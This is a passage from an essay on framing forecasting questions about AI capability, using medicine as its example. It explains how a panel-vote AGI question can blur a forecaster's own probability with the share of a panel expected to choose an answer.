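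The obvious objection is that people don't care about performance on one axis. People who wonder whether AI will be superhuman at medicine want to know whether they will live longer, or whether their daughter should become a doctor, and a five-point lead in diagnosis doesn't answer either question.

That is a real drawback, but the vague question doesn't answer them either. It lets two people agree in 2026 and then both claim to have been right in 2029. It is better to ask separate, precise questions about diagnosis, patients' survival, surgery, and how many consultations take place without a doctor. A forecaster might give them 80%, 40%, 5% and 20%, which is far more informative than a single 50% for "medicine".

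Another way to keep a broad question is to have a panel vote on the answer, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for AGI. People who disagree about what AGI is can still agree on the vote count. But the forecast is then about the panel's opinion, which can cause confusion. According to *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Institute asked what share of its panel would later choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

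A forecaster's probability for an outcome can be very different from the share of a panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The most likely share is 5%. If the forecaster gives that answer and readers take it as the probability of rapid progress, it will be a quarter of the 20% the forecaster actually believes. According to the post, the Institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

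In medicine, the right forecasting question depends on who will use the answer. A patient deciding whether to trust an AI's diagnosis could use the question about diagnosis with almost no changes. The parent of a future doctor would learn more from the questions about surgery and consultations without a doctor, with deadlines closer to 2040.
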